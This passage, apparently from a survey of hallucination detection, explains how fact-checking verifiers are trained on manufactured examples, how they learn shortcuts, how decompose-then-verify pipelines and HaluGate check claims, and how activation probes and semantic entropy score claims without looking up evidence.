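Every claim in the table is supported by some articles and unsupported by others. The statement about capacity, for instance, is labeled supported twice and unsupported twice. A verifier that does not use the article cannot distinguish these cases. The whole claim is also unsupported whenever either of its facts is, so the verifier has to check both.

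### Removing sentences from real documents

Articles that GPT-4 writes to order may not resemble the documents a verifier checks in practice, so the document-to-claim method starts from about 300 real news articles of around 500 words each. It splits each article into three passages, and GPT-4 summarises each passage in one sentence of at most 15 words. The developers assume these summaries are faithful, since models rarely make mistakes on such short passages. Each summary is a claim, which GPT-3.5 again splits into facts and then merges them into shorter claims.

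The method then deletes one sentence at a time from the passage. After each deletion, GPT-4 judges whether the shortened passage still entails each fact. A claim keeps the label "supported" only if all of its facts are still entailed. In one example, the summary says that postponed films could cost cinemas $500 million. The passage attributes about $400 million to three big films in one sentence and $100 million or more to smaller ones in the next, so deleting either sentence should leave the claim unsupported.

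Each summary is also paired with the other two passages from its article. News articles often repeat information, so a passage may support a summary that GPT-4 wrote from another. In the film example, the opening passage estimates the loss at $400 million to $600 million, which supports the $500 million figure, but the last passage does not support it.

The labels from both methods are noisy. Three of the developers independently checked 40 examples from each method and settled their disagreements by discussion. The automatic labels matched their consensus 80% of the time for claim-to-document and 78% for document-to-claim, though with samples this small, either figure could be off by about 12 percentage points. The three people's individual labels matched the consensus 85% and 88% of the time, so some of the noise comes from cases that are hard to decide. For example, one claim said that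 a woman lived with a man and later married him in a certain village. The document mentioned only that the couple lived there after the wedding, which suggests but does not establish that they married there.

### Training and original results

The two methods produced about 7,000 examples each, or 14,000 in all. These contain only about 2,000 distinct claims from the first method and 1,400 from the second, so on average each claim appears with several documents. The developers added 21,000 examples from Adversarial NLI, a dataset of entailment problems that people wrote to mislead existing models, and chose problems that had misled a model. Adversarial NLI has separate labels for claims that a text contradicts and claims that it neither supports nor contradicts. The developers merged both into "unsupported".

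They then trained three existing language models, the best of which was Flan-T5-large with 770 million parameters. Training minimised the standard cross-entropy loss. If y is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for an unsupported one, and q is the verifier's probability that the claim is supported, the loss for one example is:

loss = −y ln q − (1 − y) ln(1 − q)

With q = 0.9, the loss is 0.11 if the label is "supported" and 2.30 if it is "unsupported". Confident verdicts that disagree with the label therefore produce a large loss, even when the label is wrong. The developers saved the document-to-claim examples for a final round of training. This worked better than mixing all the examples together, perhaps because ending on real documents kept the verifier from adapting too closely to GPT-4's articles.

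The test benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, combines ten human-labeled datasets. Most of its claims are unaltered language model outputs, so the results show how well training on manufactured examples transfers to natural errors.

| Verifier | Balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 75.3% |
| MiniCheck, all training data | 74.7% |
| Without claim-to-document | 72.7% |
| Without document-to-claim | 71.5% |
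| Adversarial NLI only | 59.9% |
| AlignScore, the best earlier specialised verifier | 70.4% |

MiniCheck, a small verifier, almost matched GPT-4, which was among the strongest models available in early 2024. Checking the 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. AlignScore had trained on 4.7 million examples, over a hundred times as many as MiniCheck.

When the developers removed parts of the training data, the results suggested that the two methods overlap, since either one alone brings most of the benefit. Removing both caused a drop of 14.8 points, but this somewhat overstates the benefit of the manufactured examples because the comparison used a fixed threshold of 0.5. When the developers tuned the threshold for each dataset, the verifier trained only on Adversarial NLI rose to 69.1%, against 75.1% for the full version. More than half of the original gap therefore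 came from a badly placed threshold, and about six points came from better ranking of claims.

The developers also tried a simpler approach, in which GPT-4 either wrote a supporting article in one go and then edited it so that it no longer supported the claim, or altered a correct summary to introduce an error. Verifiers trained on these examples did poorly on examples from the full methods, and one scored below chance. The comparison favours the full methods because they also supplied the test examples, but it shows that GPT-4's unguided fabrications didn't teach the verifiers to combine facts from several sentences.

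### Longer chains of evidence

MiniCheck's examples require a verifier to combine sentences within one short document. Seo and colleagues found that a later version with 7 billion parameters still did much worse than larger models when a claim needed longer reasoning. They made training data for such cases from Wikipedia. A language model extracts a fact from an article, writes a question about it, and answers the question from another article. For example, it might extract "Computers can execute programs" from the article on computers, write the question "What is a computer program?", and find the answer in the article on programs. Repeating this produces a chain of facts with a document for each, and the model then combines the facts into one statement. To make unsupported examples, the procedure removes some of the documents or changes a detail in the statement.

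Seo and colleagues added 25,200 of these examples to 57,000 from Adversarial NLI and trained an 8-billion-parameter model called ClearCheck. Llama 3.1 405B wrote both the statements and the answers that ClearCheck was trained to imitate. They trained it on each example both to give a verdict immediately and to reason step by step first, averaging the two losses.

The new data raised macro F1 from 81.1 to 83.8 on the cleaned benchmark that Seo and colleagues built. The gains were largest on claims that take several steps to check. The score rose from 75.6 to 81.0 on HoVer, whose claims draw on several Wikipedia articles, and from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench, which includes tables and other complex formats. It hardly changed on ordinary claims about model outputs (80.8 to 81.1). When Seo and colleagues trained on the same data without the step-by-step reasoning, the overall score was only 80.9,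 about the same as without the multi-hop examples.

### Training a verifier to explain its verdict

A score doesn't show what a later correction step should fix in a claim. Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, trained a verifier to point out the relevant evidence, name the type of error, justify the verdict and write a correction. Their training examples begin with a correct summary of a news or encyclopedia article. One language model finds the supporting passage for each sentence, then it and two others vote on whether the passage is sufficient. If they vote no, a model rewrites the sentence and the three vote again, until the sentence passes.

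A language model then introduces one error of a specified type. It first analyses the sentence, then plans the change and explains why the result is false. Because the correct sentence and the explanation already exist, every false summary comes with its own correction and justification. There are six types of error, which the pipeline produces in nine ways:

| Type | Example of how the error arises |
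|---|---|
| Predicate | "The company forecast growth" becomes "The company grew" |
| Entity | "Net revenue attributable to the parent company" becomes "net revenue" |
| Circumstance | A time or place changes |
| Co-reference | A pronoun points to the wrong person, or one person gets another's actions |
| Discourse link | Cause and effect, or before and after, trade places |
| Extrinsic | A plausible detail appears that the article lacks |

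Several of these are subtler than the swaps used for FactCC. The pipeline produced 15,660 training examples from 1,263 articles. Human annotators examined 100 of them and found no problem in 78. In five, the introduced error or its description was faulty, for instance because the altered summary was not false. Most of the other flaws were in the original summaries or the extracted evidence.

On Bai and colleagues' own test set of 519 manufactured examples, their better verifier, which has 8 billion parameters, reached a balanced accuracy of 92.3% across the six error types and "no error". The best prompted model, GPT-4o, reached 64.7%. Most of this lead came from naming the error type. When the task was only to detect whether a summary contained any error, the scores were 93.5% and 90.0%. The verifier also took about 38 seconds to check and explain each of these long examples, a long wait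 if the check has to finish before a user sees the answer.

### Learning the marks of forgery

A classifier uses whatever separates the two labels in its training data, which may be unrelated to truth. If people wrote the true claims in a dataset and a language model wrote the false ones, the classifier could do well by detecting the language model's style. Researchers call this shortcut learning. In use, a language model writes every claim the classifier checks, so style no longer distinguishes false claims from true ones.

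A classifier can score well on test data and still do no better than chance on a generator's output. Suppose a phrase appears in 90% of the manufactured fabrications but only 10% of the true claims. A classifier that flags the phrase has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% on held-out data from the same source. If the phrase appears in 30% of a generator's false claims and 30% of its true ones, the same classifier's recall and false positive rate are both 30%, which is no better than flagging claims at random.

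One remedy is to match the style of the manufactured fabrications to that of the correct texts. *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (2024) describes a pipeline that does this, and reports a closer match than HaluEval's method achieves. Detectors trained on the pipeline's output also worked across generators, error patterns and tasks.

MiniCheck pairs examples so that the same claim appears with both labels, which removes most but not all of the clues in the claim. In the Tijuana example, the whole claim is unsupported in three of four cases, the statement about the number of people in one, and the statement about capacity in two. A classifier given only the claims could learn to reject the whole claim and accept the statement about the number of people, which would get eight of the twelve labels right instead of the six expected from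 guessing. Length is also a clue, because longer claims contain more facts that may be unsupported. The documents may also contain clues, such as an abrupt transition where a sentence is missing.

### Tests that leave out the evidence

A claim-only baseline, which is a classifier trained on the claims and labels without the documents, tests directly for such clues. Nobody can judge support without the document, so any score well above chance must come from clues in the wording or from general knowledge about which claims are likely to be true. In a related test, Bai and colleagues trained a small language model on their data to see whether surface features could explain their results. It reached only 25.7% over seven classes, where chance is 14.3%. But this model also saw the documents and never learned the task properly, so its low score doesn't show that the claims are free of clues.

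Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, used an even cruder baseline on RAGTruth and found that a dataset of natural errors can still contain shortcuts. Annotators had found errors in 86% of Llama-2-7B's responses when it turned structured data into prose, but in only 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. Their rule flagged every response to the structured-data task and passed everything else. It reached an AUROC of 0.71 without using the text of the responses, while published detectors that use the model's internal activations scored between 0.70 and 0.75.

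One of those detectors, ReDeEP, had an AUROC of 0.73 on the whole dataset but only 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on structured data. Much of its overall score came from telling the tasks apart, which is easy because the structured-data prompts use a distinctive format that a simple classifier could recognise from the activations every time. RAGTruth reported results for each task separately, so the fault is in later work that pooled them.

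A detector could also use the identity of the generator as a clue. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports error rates on RAGTruth's question-answering task from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B. A detector that recognised GPT-4's style and passed all its answers would be right about more than 95% of them but would miss every error.

Some test sets introduce another artefact for detectors that read activations by using teacher forcing, which means running a ready-made answer through a model instead of letting the model write its own. According to *PARALLAX* (2026), this inflated AUROC by up to 0.43 in four of six widely used datasets, and most established detectors fell to near chance once the experiments controlled for it. Two supervised probes still reached 0.91 on HaluBench, but every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth.

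### Tests on new forgers and real errors

A verifier that has learned one model's style of fabrication should do worse on another's. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of false statements in peer reviews of scientific papers, tested this with detectors trained only on errors inserted by Qwen3-32B. When two other models inserted the errors, scores on the benchmark's three tasks mostly changed by 0.05 or less. Bai and colleagues found a larger change when they had DeepSeek-V3.2 introduce the errors in a new test set. The balanced accuracy of their better verifier fell from 92.3% to 81.5%. The new errors may have been harder to detect, since GPT-4o, which had not been trained on any of this data, fell further, from 64.7% to 44.2%.

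Both tests changed the forging model but kept the recipe, including the list of error types, so a verifier could pass by learning the recipe. Natural errors are a stricter test, with mixed results. MiniCheck scored well on those in LLM-AggreFact. The best HalluPeer detector found all 20 genuine errors that annotators had identified in 1,161 real reviews, but its false positive rate was 22.1%. If each error was in a different review, the detector also flagged about 252 sound reviews, so only about 7% of its flags were correct. With only 20 errors, its true recall could be well below 100%.

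After training or tuning on RAGTruth, the detectors that Dubanowska and colleagues tested had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.55 on SQuAD, another question-answering dataset. RAGTruth's human labels on natural errors therefore produced detectors that failed elsewhere, while MiniCheck's manufactured examples produced one that worked on ten datasets. This suggests that realistic errors alone are not enough to train a detector that transfers, although the comparison is imperfect because MiniCheck reads the document and the others read activations.

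Training on manufactured examples can make a verifier worse at checking real model output. Bai and colleagues trained a second verifier on the same 15,660 examples, but with only two labels, "hallucinated" and "no error". On their manufactured test set, this raised balanced accuracy from 51.2% for the untrained model to 82.7%. On six benchmarks made up mostly of real model outputs, however, average macro F1 fell from 73.6 to 69.9. The verifier may have learned shortcuts, or it may have learned to flag claims too readily because 78% of the training examples were false. The version that also learned to give evidence, error types and corrections trained on the same skewed mixture, yet it averaged 83.7 on those six benchmarks. Bai and colleagues attribute the difference to the detailed labels and sentence-by-sentence analysis, which require the verifier to locate an error and give the document's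 version instead.

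## How does a verifier check a claim against evidence?

An evidence-reading verifier such as MiniCheck judges one claim against one document. A language model's answer usually mixes many claims with opinions and advice, and may come without a document to check it against. Most systems therefore add several steps around the verifier, which researchers call "decompose-then-verify".

### One paragraph, step by step

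Suppose a model writes, "The Eiffel Tower is the loveliest sight in Paris. It opened in 1899 and consists mostly of wrought iron. Gustave Eiffel's company built it for a world's fair." A full check goes as follows:

1. The system selects what is worth checking. "Loveliest" is an opinion, but the first sentence also places the tower in Paris, which a source can confirm.
2. It rewrites each sentence to make sense on its own (decontextualisation). "It opened in 1899" becomes "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899".
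3. It splits the sentences into claims (decomposition).
4. It retrieves evidence for each claim, often using the claim itself as the search query.
5. The verifier scores each claim against each document.
6. The system combines the scores into a verdict on each claim, and sometimes on the whole answer.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one model carries out the first three steps in a single call. Before splitting a sentence, the model lists relationships that splitting can destroy, such as cause, time and attribution. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of a sentence stating that a karate title solidified Chuck Norris's reputation. If the sentence is split, a system could confirm the title and the reputation separately without confirming that the title solidified the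 reputation.

Suppose a search for the tower returns two pages. Both give its location and its opening date, 1889. Page A names the builder but not the fair, while page B mentions the fair and the iron but not the builder. A verifier that scores support from 0 to 1 might produce these results, with a threshold of 0.5:

| Claim | Page A | Page B | Best score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | Supported |
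| The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | Flagged |
| The Eiffel Tower consists mostly of wrought iron | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.97 | Supported |
| Gustave Eiffel's company built the Eiffel Tower for a world's fair | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 | Flagged |

### Combining the scores

The table follows *MiniCheck*'s rule, which accepts a claim if at least one document supports it. The verifier scores the claim against each document, and the claim's final score is the highest of these.

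The last claim is true, but it fails because neither page confirms all of it. Joining the pages into one document would solve this, as would splitting the claim into one about the builder and one about the fair. The rule also becomes more lenient as the search returns more pages. If a verifier has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting a false claim based on any one page, and these errors are independent, it has a 40% chance of accepting the claim when it checks ten pages. A page that contradicts the claim makes no difference if another page supports it.

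The usual score for a whole answer is the share of its claims that the evidence supports. The paragraph about the tower scores 50%, although three of its four claims are true. This score is better for comparing models than for deciding what to show a reader, because it gives every claim the same weight. An answer with 40 claims would score 97.5% if its only unsupported claim were a dangerously wrong drug dose.

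*CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) uses a stricter rule. A text is false if any part is false, unverifiable if no part is false but at least one is unverifiable, and true otherwise. This can catch the wrong dose, but the verifier's mistakes add up. If a verifier wrongly flags 5% of good claims, and its errors are again independent, an answer made up of 30 good claims passes only 21% of the time. A check-and-revise loop can avoid this problem by acting on each claim separately.

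### From FActScore to VeriScore

The procedure took its present form in 2023 and 2024. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so a verdict on each sentence was too coarse. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. Annotators then split the biographies into atomic facts and checked each one against Wikipedia. The score for one answer is:

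f = (number of facts the source supports) / (number of facts in the answer)

A model's FActScore is the average share of facts in its answers that the source supports, counting only the prompts it answers. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searched the web, 71.5%. Min and colleagues assume that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these roughly meet those conditions. A model can raise its score by writing less, since the score doesn't account for what an answer leaves out.

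Human checking cost $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages and asks a language model whether each fact is true. With the best choice of method for each system, its scores came within 2 percentage points of the human ones. These scores are averages, so errors on individual facts can cancel out. ChatGPT judged individual facts better than a smaller model did, but its averages were often further off because it mostly erred by accepting unsupported facts. The individual verdicts matter more than the averages for deciding which claims to show.

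SAFE, published by Wei and colleagues in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search and added two steps, one that rewrites vague references and one that drops irrelevant claims. Song and colleagues, who built a competing system, report that these steps were slow and that the filtering step removed some claims worth checking. They also found that SAFE extracted trivia such as "3.2 is a number" and split sentences too finely. From one sentence about Longwood House, it produced separate claims that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, and that it is one of the best such museums. Trivially true claims like the first raise an answer's score without making the answer more accurate.

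VeriScore extracts only claims that can be checked against a source. Each claim describes one event or state, along with necessary details such as the time and place. The model that extracts the claims receives up to three sentences before the current one and one after, so it can resolve pronouns. Human raters who compared VeriScore's claim lists with another system's preferred VeriScore's in 93% of cases.

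VeriScore also takes a measure of coverage from SAFE. If an answer has n claims and S of them are supported, its precision is S/n and its recall is S/K, capped at 1, where K is the median number of claims that the tested models write for that kind of question. These describe the answer, unlike the verifier's precision and recall defined earlier. With 12 claims, 9 of them supported, and K = 20, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.45, and the score, their harmonic mean, is 0.56. Deleting every doubtful claim can lower recall, so it doesn't guarantee a better score, but the measure favours long answers even when a short one would do. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still used VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model, and *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster version.

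### Does splitting help?

*MiniCheck* found little benefit from splitting sentences into separate claims when the verifier already had a suitable document. Splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy by 0.3 points to 75.6%, but doubled the cost of its checks. It lowered the accuracy of the best MiniCheck model by 1.4 points to 73.3%. Rewriting sentences to stand alone didn't improve any of the verifiers tested, perhaps because a verifier can often work out from the document who "he" is. The paper still recommends rewriting sentences before a search, because a search engine doesn't have that document.

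The results look different when the system also has to find evidence. Vinod and Erk (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking*, built a pipeline that checks a claim against one scientific abstract. It splits the claim into facts of at most 25 words and matches each with a short passage from the abstract. A 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck then scores the fact. A score of 0.80 or more counts as supported and 0.25 or less as refuted. For scores in between, the system searches trusted medical websites and runs the verifier again with what it finds. Finally, a language model weighs the verdicts. They tested the pipeline on 300 examples from BioNLI, a biomedical dataset:

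| Version | F1 |
|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 66.7% |
| Without web search | 62.0% |
| Without splitting | 60.3% |
| With a majority vote instead of the final language model | 52.1% |
| MiniCheck alone, on the whole claim | 60.7% |

Splitting and search together gained 6 points over MiniCheck alone, while splitting without search gained only 1.3 and search without splitting gained nothing. With 300 examples, differences of a point or two could be chance, but the pattern makes sense because a search for one fact is more likely to find a relevant page than a search for several at once.

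Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, found a similar dependence on evidence in 399 complex rumours from Twitter. A language model given each whole rumour with all its evidence had a macro F1 of 56.4%. When they split the rumours, gave each part its own evidence and supplied the correct verdict on each part, the score rose to 62.7%. When they repeated all the evidence for every part instead, still with the correct verdicts, the score was 58.7%, a gain that could be due to chance. Both of these higher scores are best cases, because a real system doesn't know the correct verdicts. Without those verdicts, splitting lowered the score to 54.9%, even when each part had its own evidence. On another dataset, MMM-Fact, splitting without separate evidence for each part or correct verdicts lowered the score from 75.5% to 68.8%.

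How finely a system splits claims also affects its accuracy. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that splitting raised accuracy by 25.8 points on complex scientific claims but by only 0.2 on FEVER, whose claims are already atomic. But the paper describes its rule for combining verdicts in two conflicting ways, so the source of the gains is unclear. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) found that forcing short claims into fixed slots (who, what, when, where, why and how) reduced accuracy, while splitting them into atomic claims gave results much closer to those for unsplit claims. According to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), some verifiers do better on pieces larger than a single fact.

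Magomere and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a splitter to suit its verifier. The splitter tried different outputs and learned from two rewards, one if the verifier's combined verdict matched the correct label and another if a second language model judged the claims well formed. The trained splitter produced about 8 claims per text on average and reached a macro F1 of 71.8%, compared with 23 claims and 65.5% for FActScore's prompt. VeriScore's prompt, without this training, also produced about 8 claims and reached 69.8%, so most of the improvement over FActScore's prompt did not require reinforcement learning.

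Splitting can also introduce errors. Eldifrawi and colleagues illustrate the step with "Earth is a blue, flat star", which they split into claims that Earth is blue, a star, and round. Because "flat" has become "round", a verifier would approve a claim the text never made and miss the false claim that Earth is flat. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) recommends discarding any claim that the original sentence does not entail, though this cannot restore a claim lost in splitting. In one test, the filter removed an average of 1.2 out of 43.5 claims.

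Even where splitting doesn't improve accuracy, it shows which part of a sentence is wrong, and a later correction step needs to know that.

### Three designs for the verifier

Some verifiers are small encoders, networks that read text and output labels instead of writing new text. LettuceDetect, for example, reads the evidence, question and answer together, then estimates whether each token of the answer is unsupported by the evidence. It checks the whole answer in a single pass, without first splitting it or resolving pronouns. The output marks the location of a problem but doesn't explain it.

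A fine-tuned language model such as MiniCheck outputs one probability for each pair of claim and document. This makes it easy to set a threshold for each claim, but the model must run once for every pair.

The third design writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. On the BioNLI examples, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had a balanced accuracy of 65.8%, compared with 61.4% for MiniCheck, but on claims about climate the gap was only 0.6 points. Akhter and colleagues found a larger gap when they had models judge the separate parts of rumours. Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model with no training on the task, reached a macro F1 of 56.9%, while a trained encoder reached 41.9%. The encoder was far smaller and had only 929 training examples, so reasoning may explain little of that difference. The ClearCheck experiment described earlier is a better test because it compared training with and without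 reasoning on the same data, and it found that reasoning added about 3 points.

The gain has a price, since a reasoning verifier has to write many tokens for each verdict, while an encoder writes none.

### The cost of one biography

The biographies in the FActScore study were about 110 to 150 words long and contained 26 to 41 facts. *MiniCheck* points out that checking each fact against five documents would take 130 to 205 checks. At the average cost per check in its 2024 tests, 205 checks would cost about $1.69 with GPT-4 and less than half a cent with MiniCheck, not counting the cost of splitting the text into facts and searching for documents.

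Time can be a bigger obstacle than money if the check has to finish before the reader sees the answer. Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to evaluate 400 answers with commercial models, or about $2.60 each. They then trained open models to do the same work without these fees. On one graphics processor, the open models took about 36 seconds to extract the claims from each answer and about 0.7 seconds to verify each claim. An answer with 30 claims would take nearly a minute, although running the checks in parallel would shorten this.

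### HaluGate

vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, offers a much faster check called HaluGate. It avoids most of the procedure above by using evidence that the system already has. In vLLM's example, a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was built. The model calls a tool, which returns the dates 1887–1889 and a height of 330 metres, but then answers that the tower dates from 1950 and is 500 metres tall. HaluGate compares the answer with the tool's output in three stages:

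1. A gate reads the user's request and decides whether it calls for facts. Requests for poems, code or opinions skip the other stages.
2. A token detector like LettuceDetect marks unsupported tokens in the answer, using a default threshold of 0.8, and joins neighbouring ones into spans such as "500 meters".
3. An entailment model compares each span with the evidence. It drops the flag if the evidence entails the span, and otherwise reports whether the evidence contradicts the span or merely fails to support it.

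The operator can then block the answer, add a visible warning, attach a warning that other software can read, or only log the result. The three stages add a median of 76 milliseconds, while the vLLM project estimates that using GPT-4 as a judge would take 2 to 5 seconds.

The detector alone has an F1 of only 59% for hallucinated tokens. According to vLLM, it misses nearly half of the hallucinations, and a third of its flags are wrong. A single model that also identified the kind of error, by sorting tokens into five classes, had an F1 of 21.7%. vLLM gives no F1 for the detector and entailment filter together. The filter can only remove flags, so it cannot recover hallucinations the detector missed. The detector's F1 and precision imply a recall of about 53%, so even a perfect filter, which removed every false flag and no correct one, would raise F1 only to about 69%.

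The gate's reported accuracy of 96.4% may also be optimistic. Its training examples of factual requests came from question-answering datasets, and the others from collections of stories, code and instructions. The gate could have learned to recognise the style of each collection, a shortcut like those described in the previous section. When it wrongly classes a factual request as creative, no later stage checks the answer.

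Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Semantic Router*, give the expected cost per request as:

cost = gate + p × (detector + k × filter)

Here p is the share of requests that need checking, and k is the average number of flagged spans. They estimate that 40% to 60% of requests skip the check, while vLLM's earlier description gives about 35%. With the lower figure, one flagged span and vLLM's median times, the gate reduces the average time per request from 63 milliseconds to 53. The gate saves more time when the evidence is long. With 16,000 tokens, the detector takes about 365 milliseconds, and the gate reduces the average from 383 milliseconds to 261.

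HaluGate cannot check a factual answer if the model called no tool and the user supplied no documents. It marks such answers as unverified, which at least distinguishes them from answers that passed.

### When the evidence fails

A search often finds nothing that settles a claim. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims from model output with up to ten search results each:

| Verdict | Share of claims |
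|---|---|
| Supported | 55% |
| Contradicted | 2.8% |
| Inconclusive, because the results did not settle some part of the claim | 40% |
| Inconclusive, because the results conflicted | 2.2% |

A system that deleted every unsupported claim would have removed 45% of the claims, although the search results contradicted fewer than 3%. Some of the other unsupported claims were probably false, but checking others may have required specialist sources or information from several documents. The researchers searched extensively but found no evidence for or against one claim, that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era began in 1868.

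The evidence for a claim may also be in a document that nobody checked. Min and colleagues describe a claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*. The annotators marked it as unsupported because Arbore's Wikipedia page didn't mention this, but the newspaper's page did. Verifiers with only two verdicts, such as MiniCheck, cannot distinguish these cases from real contradictions. Vinod and Erk's pipeline has the same weakness because it treats a low support score as a refutation.

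Outdated evidence causes another kind of error, since a claim can be true when written and false a year later. Eldifrawi and colleagues looked for cases where three language models, given fresh search results, all disagreed with a dataset's label. They attributed the disagreement to outdated or incomplete evidence in 57 of the 500 cases in the AVeriTeC test set, 73 of 733 in CoverBench and 245 of 5,000 in FACTors. These counts may be too high. One example is the claim that the US Surgeon General "previously said" that masks did not protect the general public from coronavirus. The newer evidence showed that officials later reversed this advice, and all three models labeled the claim false, but the reversal doesn't change what the Surgeon General had said. Recent evidence therefore helps only if the verifier also considers the date the claim refers to.

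When sources conflict, the best-document rule counts the claim as supported because one source supports it. Under VeriScore's instructions, human annotators mark such a claim as inconclusive. Vinod and Erk's system likewise abstains when web results conflict with the document it was given. Abstaining is safer, but one inaccurate page can then prevent a true claim from being verified.

A source can also be wrong. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia page that correctly listed one award for a film's debut director in a table but mentioned several in the text. PerplexityAI had repeated the error. A citation also doesn't show that anyone has checked the sentence it is attached to. PerplexityAI attached citations to 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

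Eldifrawi and colleagues try to reduce such errors by preferring primary sources, such as official records, to news reports. However, a primary source can have a stake in the claim. In one of their examples, news outlets reported that President Trump's claim about the previous administration's research spending was false, but the system's preferred source was the White House website, which the president's own staff run. Someone could also publish a false page on purpose, and under the best-document rule one such page would be enough to support a fabrication. Limiting searches to trusted sites, as Vinod and Erk do, makes this harder but leaves more claims with no evidence.

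## Can a model's internal activity reveal a fabrication without looking anything up?

Verifiers that read evidence can't help when nobody can find any, and searching for it takes time. A probe avoids both problems because it needs only the activations a language model already computes as it processes a claim.

### From activations to a score

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list, partly using the lists for earlier tokens. These numbers are called activations, and the list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, a hidden state has 2,304 numbers. Individual numbers rarely have an obvious meaning, but patterns across many of them can carry information about the topic, the grammar or the likely next word.

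To build a probe, researchers run labelled claims through the model, save the hidden states from a chosen layer, and fit a classifier to them. The simplest kind is linear:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here h is the hidden state and w is a list of weights, one for each activation. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, b shifts the total, and σ converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. For example, with three activations, h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.8, 0.3, −1) and b = −0.2 give a total of 0.6 and a score of 0.65. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the same cross-entropy loss that MiniCheck uses, and leaves the language model unchanged.

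If a probe is trained with fabrications labeled 1, a high score means that the hidden state looks more like those of the fabrications in the training data than those of the good claims. The probe doesn't compare the claim with a record of the facts, so it can learn shortcuts like any other trained verifier. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) repeats an old warning that an accurate probe may not be measuring the property it is named after.

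### SAPLMA and the problem of transfer

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) introduced SAPLMA, an early and influential probe trained on the activations of language models as they read true and false statements. On topics left out of the training data, its accuracy was between 60% and 80%, while asking the model directly, with a few worked examples, gave at most 56%. Azaria and Mitchell took this as evidence that a model's internal state can reveal whether a statement is true, even if the model did not write it.

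SAPLMA did less well in later tests. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that its accuracy fell to chance when they negated the test sentences, according to Dubanowska and colleagues. The classifier may have learned something like "true and contains no negation", which gives the right answer only for sentences without negation. Vazhentsev and colleagues trained a linear version of SAPLMA on claims from PopQA, a set of trivia questions, using Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUROC was 0.89 on new claims from PopQA but averaged 0.68 on eight other datasets.

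### Signals that need no labels

A simpler approach is to measure how uncertain the model is, which requires no labelled claims. The perplexity of a single token is one divided by the probability the model gave it, so a token with a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Both measures mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording, since a model can give one date nearly all the probability but split it evenly between "opened" and "was inaugurated".

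Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to remove doubt about wording. The system samples several answers to the same question and groups those that entail each other. If p(c) is the share of answers in group c, then:

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Ten answers that all give the same date have an entropy of 0, a seven-to-three split between two dates gives 0.61, and ten different dates give 2.30. A model that guesses birthdays at random would therefore have a high semantic entropy. The model described earlier that always states the same wrong birthday would score 0, the same as a model that always states the correct one.

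Because sampling ten answers and comparing them is slow, Jannik Kossen and colleagues trained probes in 2024 to predict semantic entropy from hidden states. These probes are somewhat less accurate than sampling, according to Obeso and colleagues, but like sampling, they don't require anyone to label answers as true or false. Measures of uncertainty may become less useful as models improve. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) argues that when models say they are unsure more often, their remaining errors are mostly confident.

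### Scoring names and dates as the model writes them

Most early probes judged short answers to trivia questions. Obeso and colleagues wanted to find the false parts of long answers while the model was still writing. They asked models for detailed answers about research topics, famous people and court cases, often with citations. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer, including names, dates, quantities and references, and used web search to label them. A person who independently checked 50 of these labels agreed with 84%.

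They chose entities instead of claims because an entity has a clear beginning and end. A claim may not be complete until the end of a sentence, and splitting a sentence into atomic claims changes its wording, so the claims no longer line up with the original tokens. The probe can score an entity as soon as the model has written it, early enough to trigger a correction.

The probe is linear and reads a layer about 95% of the way through the network. It gives every token i a score pᵢ, and the score for an entity is the highest score of any token in it. The training loss has two parts:

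loss = (1 − ω) Σᵢ aᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ for i in s)

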